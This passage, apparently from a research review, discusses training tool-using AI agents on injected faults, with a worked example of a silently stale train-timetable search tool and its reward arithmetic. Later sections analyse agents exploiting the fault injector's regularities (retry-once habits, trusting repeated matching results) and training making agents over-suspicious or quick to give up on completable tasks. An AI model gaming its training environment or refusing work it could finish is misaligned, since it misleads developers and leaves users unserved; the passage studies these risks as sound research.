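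The study doesn't break down its results by type of noise, so it can't show whether agents got better at handling silent faults. Other details suggest that the gain came mainly from staying on task. In 78 per cent of the 23 shop tasks where only the trained agent succeeded under noise, the untrained agent gathered all the right information but failed to carry out the final action. The trained agent also made fewer tool calls in noisy conditions, 11.4 per task instead of 13.9. Some of the dropped calls were probably useless repeats, but an agent that had learned to cross-check doubtful results would probably make more calls.

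Agents can get better at handling errors without meeting any in training. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on tasks with spelling mistakes, confusing tool names and misleading descriptions, but no failed calls. Compared with a version trained on clean tasks, the model closed about 27 per cent of the gap between its performance under errors such as timeouts and its fault-free performance. The researchers attribute this to more persistent retrying. That habit doesn't help with silent faults, which give the agent no reason to retry, and none of the benchmark's 22 disturbances is a silent wrong result.

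Too many failures during training can also disrupt learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tools randomly unavailable while training a 3-billion-parameter model. It reports that mild failure rates did little harm, but a rate of 10 per cent made learning slower and less stable. Bench2Robust trained with a 40 per cent fault rate, but half of its attempts at each task were free of faults, and it raised the difficulty in steps.

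### What would a realistic training fault look like?

The cloud studies suggest six properties that a training fault should have. This is design reasoning, and none of the experiments above tests it.

| Property | Cloud example | Version for training | What existing environments lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | ZooKeeper served reads while writes hung | A tool answers some kinds of request correctly and silently fails on others | Bench2Robust blocks one tool and leaves others working, but always with an error |
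| Intermittent | Disks swung between normal speed and very low speed | Faults come in spells, with healthy periods between them | Bench2Robust's random faults are independent from one call to the next |
| Worsening | Memory needed more and more corrections | The fault grows during a task | NoisyAgent increases noise over the course of training, not within a task |
| Dependent on the request | A processor core failed on some numbers only | The same request always triggers the fault, and similar ones don't | Bench2Robust's random faults ignore what the agent asked |
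| Converted from another fault | A dead fan led to a slow disk | One hidden cause affects several tools, and an error in one becomes an empty success in another | Emptied fields imitate the symptom, but with no shared cause |
| Slow, with the time reported | Drives worked correctly at a fraction of normal speed | The harness reports how long each call took and how long it usually takes | Timeouts are error messages, and Zhou and colleagues put response times only in tool descriptions |

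Agents often check one tool against another, but this check is less reliable when both tools' faults share a cause. Two real tools may read the same outdated database, for example. In Bench2Robust, an alternative tool draws its own random faults, so its result is usually independent of the first tool's.

Slow faults would be easy to simulate, because the simulator can report a long duration without actually waiting. Suppose an agent has 60 seconds left, and a tool that normally answers in 1 second now takes 9. If the agent has four calls left to make, they will take 36 seconds, so it should stay with the tool. If it has ten left, they will take 90 seconds, so it should switch to a faster tool if there is one. The slow tool's results are still correct, so the reward should also penalise an agent that discards them just for being late.

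### A search tool that slowly goes out of date

Suppose an agent books 20 train journeys in one session and runs one search for each. The search tool reads a copy of the timetable. The program that refreshes the copy has run out of memory, so more and more records miss their updates, but the tool keeps reporting success. A second tool looks up a single train in the live timetable, which is always right but takes an extra call.

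For the first five bookings, no records are stale. From the sixth, the stale share rises by 2 percentage points with each booking and reaches 30 per cent at the twentieth. The simulator gives each record a random number between 0 and 1 at the start, and returns the old version once the stale share exceeds that number. A stale record then stays stale, however often the agent repeats the search. If the simulator drew a new random number for each search, a repeat would usually fix the problem, and the agent would learn to rely on repeating searches, which fails with a real stale copy.

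Suppose a correct booking earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each lookup subtracts 0.02, the same penalty Bench2Robust applies to each turn after the 12th. Looking up the chosen train shows whether its record is stale, and the agent can then book correctly. The expected gain from a lookup is the fraction of records that are stale minus 0.02.

| Booking | Stale share | Expected gain from a lookup |
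|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0% | −0.02 |
| 6 | 2% | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.08 |
| 15 | 20% | 0.18 |
| 20 | 30% | 0.28 |

An agent that never checks gets an average of 2.4 bookings wrong (the sum of the stale shares). One that checks every booking incurs a lookup penalty of 0.4, for a net gain of 2.0 over never checking. A third agent checks every fifth booking and, once it finds a stale record, every booking after that. Its net gain is about 0.83 in a faulty session, and its lookup penalty is only 0.08 in a healthy one.

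Which habit is best depends on how many sessions are faulty. The next table shows the average gain per session compared with never checking.

| Sessions with the fault | Check every booking | Check every fifth, then all after a stale record |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.56 | +0.28 |
| 10% | −0.16 | +0.01 |
| 1% | −0.38 | −0.07 |

An agent trained with faults in 40 per cent of sessions would learn to check everything, which would be wasteful where only 1 per cent of sessions are faulty. If a wrong booking were ten times as harmful, checking everything would become worthwhile once about 1.7 per cent of sessions were faulty.

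Training should also include healthy sessions and vary when the decline starts, how fast it goes and whether the copy recovers. Otherwise an agent could learn to start checking at the sixth booking. A lookup also would not reveal a better train that the old copy leaves out.

### Does training make agents too suspicious?

An agent rewarded for catching faults may also learn to doubt good results, and one rewarded for stopping may learn to give up on tasks it could finish. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and "cannot be determined" scores 0.3. The agent then does best to answer only when it is more than 30 per cent sure. Raising the reward for stopping to 0.8 would make it refuse many questions it would probably get right. If stopping were rewarded only when the task was impossible, the agent would still stop whenever impossibility seemed more likely than success, so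 the share of impossible tasks in training would determine how cautious it became.

The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. Bench2Robust's training left performance on fault-free tasks unchanged, and NoisyAgent's slightly improved it, so neither caused many needless refusals on those tasks. But neither tested the riskier approach of rewarding suspicion or stopping directly.

Bench2Robust's figures on handing cases to a person are harder to interpret. The agent handed over 23.7 per cent of cases before the impossible tasks appeared in training, although every task could still be completed, and 33.3 per cent afterwards. Impossible tasks made up 10 to 25 per cent of the later phases, so correct handovers could explain the whole increase, but so could a more general tendency to give up. Chen and colleagues treat the figures as a way to monitor training and don't claim that the agent learned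 when to stop.

Measuring how often an agent raises false alarms takes many trials in which the tools work. *When Tools Lie* (2026), which tests agents that solve mathematics problems with tools, measures a "false-distrust rate", the share of valid results that an agent wrongly flags. It uses 31 fault-free trials for each set-up. An agent that flagged none of the 31 could still have a true rate as high as 9 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Confirming a rate as low as the 0.6 per cent in the earlier base-rate calculation would take about 500 fault-free trials without a false alarm.

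Suspicion also does less harm if it leads to a quick check instead of a refusal. A developer could reward an agent for looking up a doubtful train and let the harness decide whether to withhold a result.

### Learning the habits of the fault injector

A model in reinforcement learning tends to exploit any regularity that earns reward, and programs that inject faults have many. In Bench2Robust, a tool never has more than two random faults in a row, so after two bad calls, a tool that isn't blocked always returns correct data on the next one. After five random faults in a task, no more occur. Silent faults change from call to call, so an agent could call twice and trust matching results. This would work in the simulator but fail with the stale timetable, which gives the same wrong answer both times.

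Retrying after an error is also always safe there, because a tool that reports an error has done nothing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since a real request may partly succeed before it fails. They also warn that training agents to persist could make them retry real services excessively.

The best direct evidence of such overfitting comes from PALADIN (Vuddanti et al.). Agents trained on injected failures alone, without GPT-5's written recoveries, settled into a "retry-once" habit and missed the points where they should have changed tools or plans. PALADIN describes this result but gives no figures.

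In Bench2Robust, the trained model with notes beat the untrained model by 28.3 points when the injector allowed at most one fault in a row, 22.2 when it allowed two and 19.9 when it allowed three. This is evidence that the lead doesn't depend on one exact limit. But the faults were still of the same nine types and independent from call to call, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the notes. The small gains on airline and telecoms tasks suggest that much of what the agent learned was specific to the shop.

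A harder test would use faults written by somebody who doesn't know how the training faults work. Panthi and Abdelfattah took a similar precaution when they tested their harness notes on faults modelled on the incidents in Wu's assistant. The person who wrote those faults saw the list of incident types and the format of the tools' results, but not the kinds of rule that the harness checked. Detection was about 46 per cent, compared with 80 per cent on the original benchmark. Nobody has yet reported a comparable test for an agent trained on silent faults.
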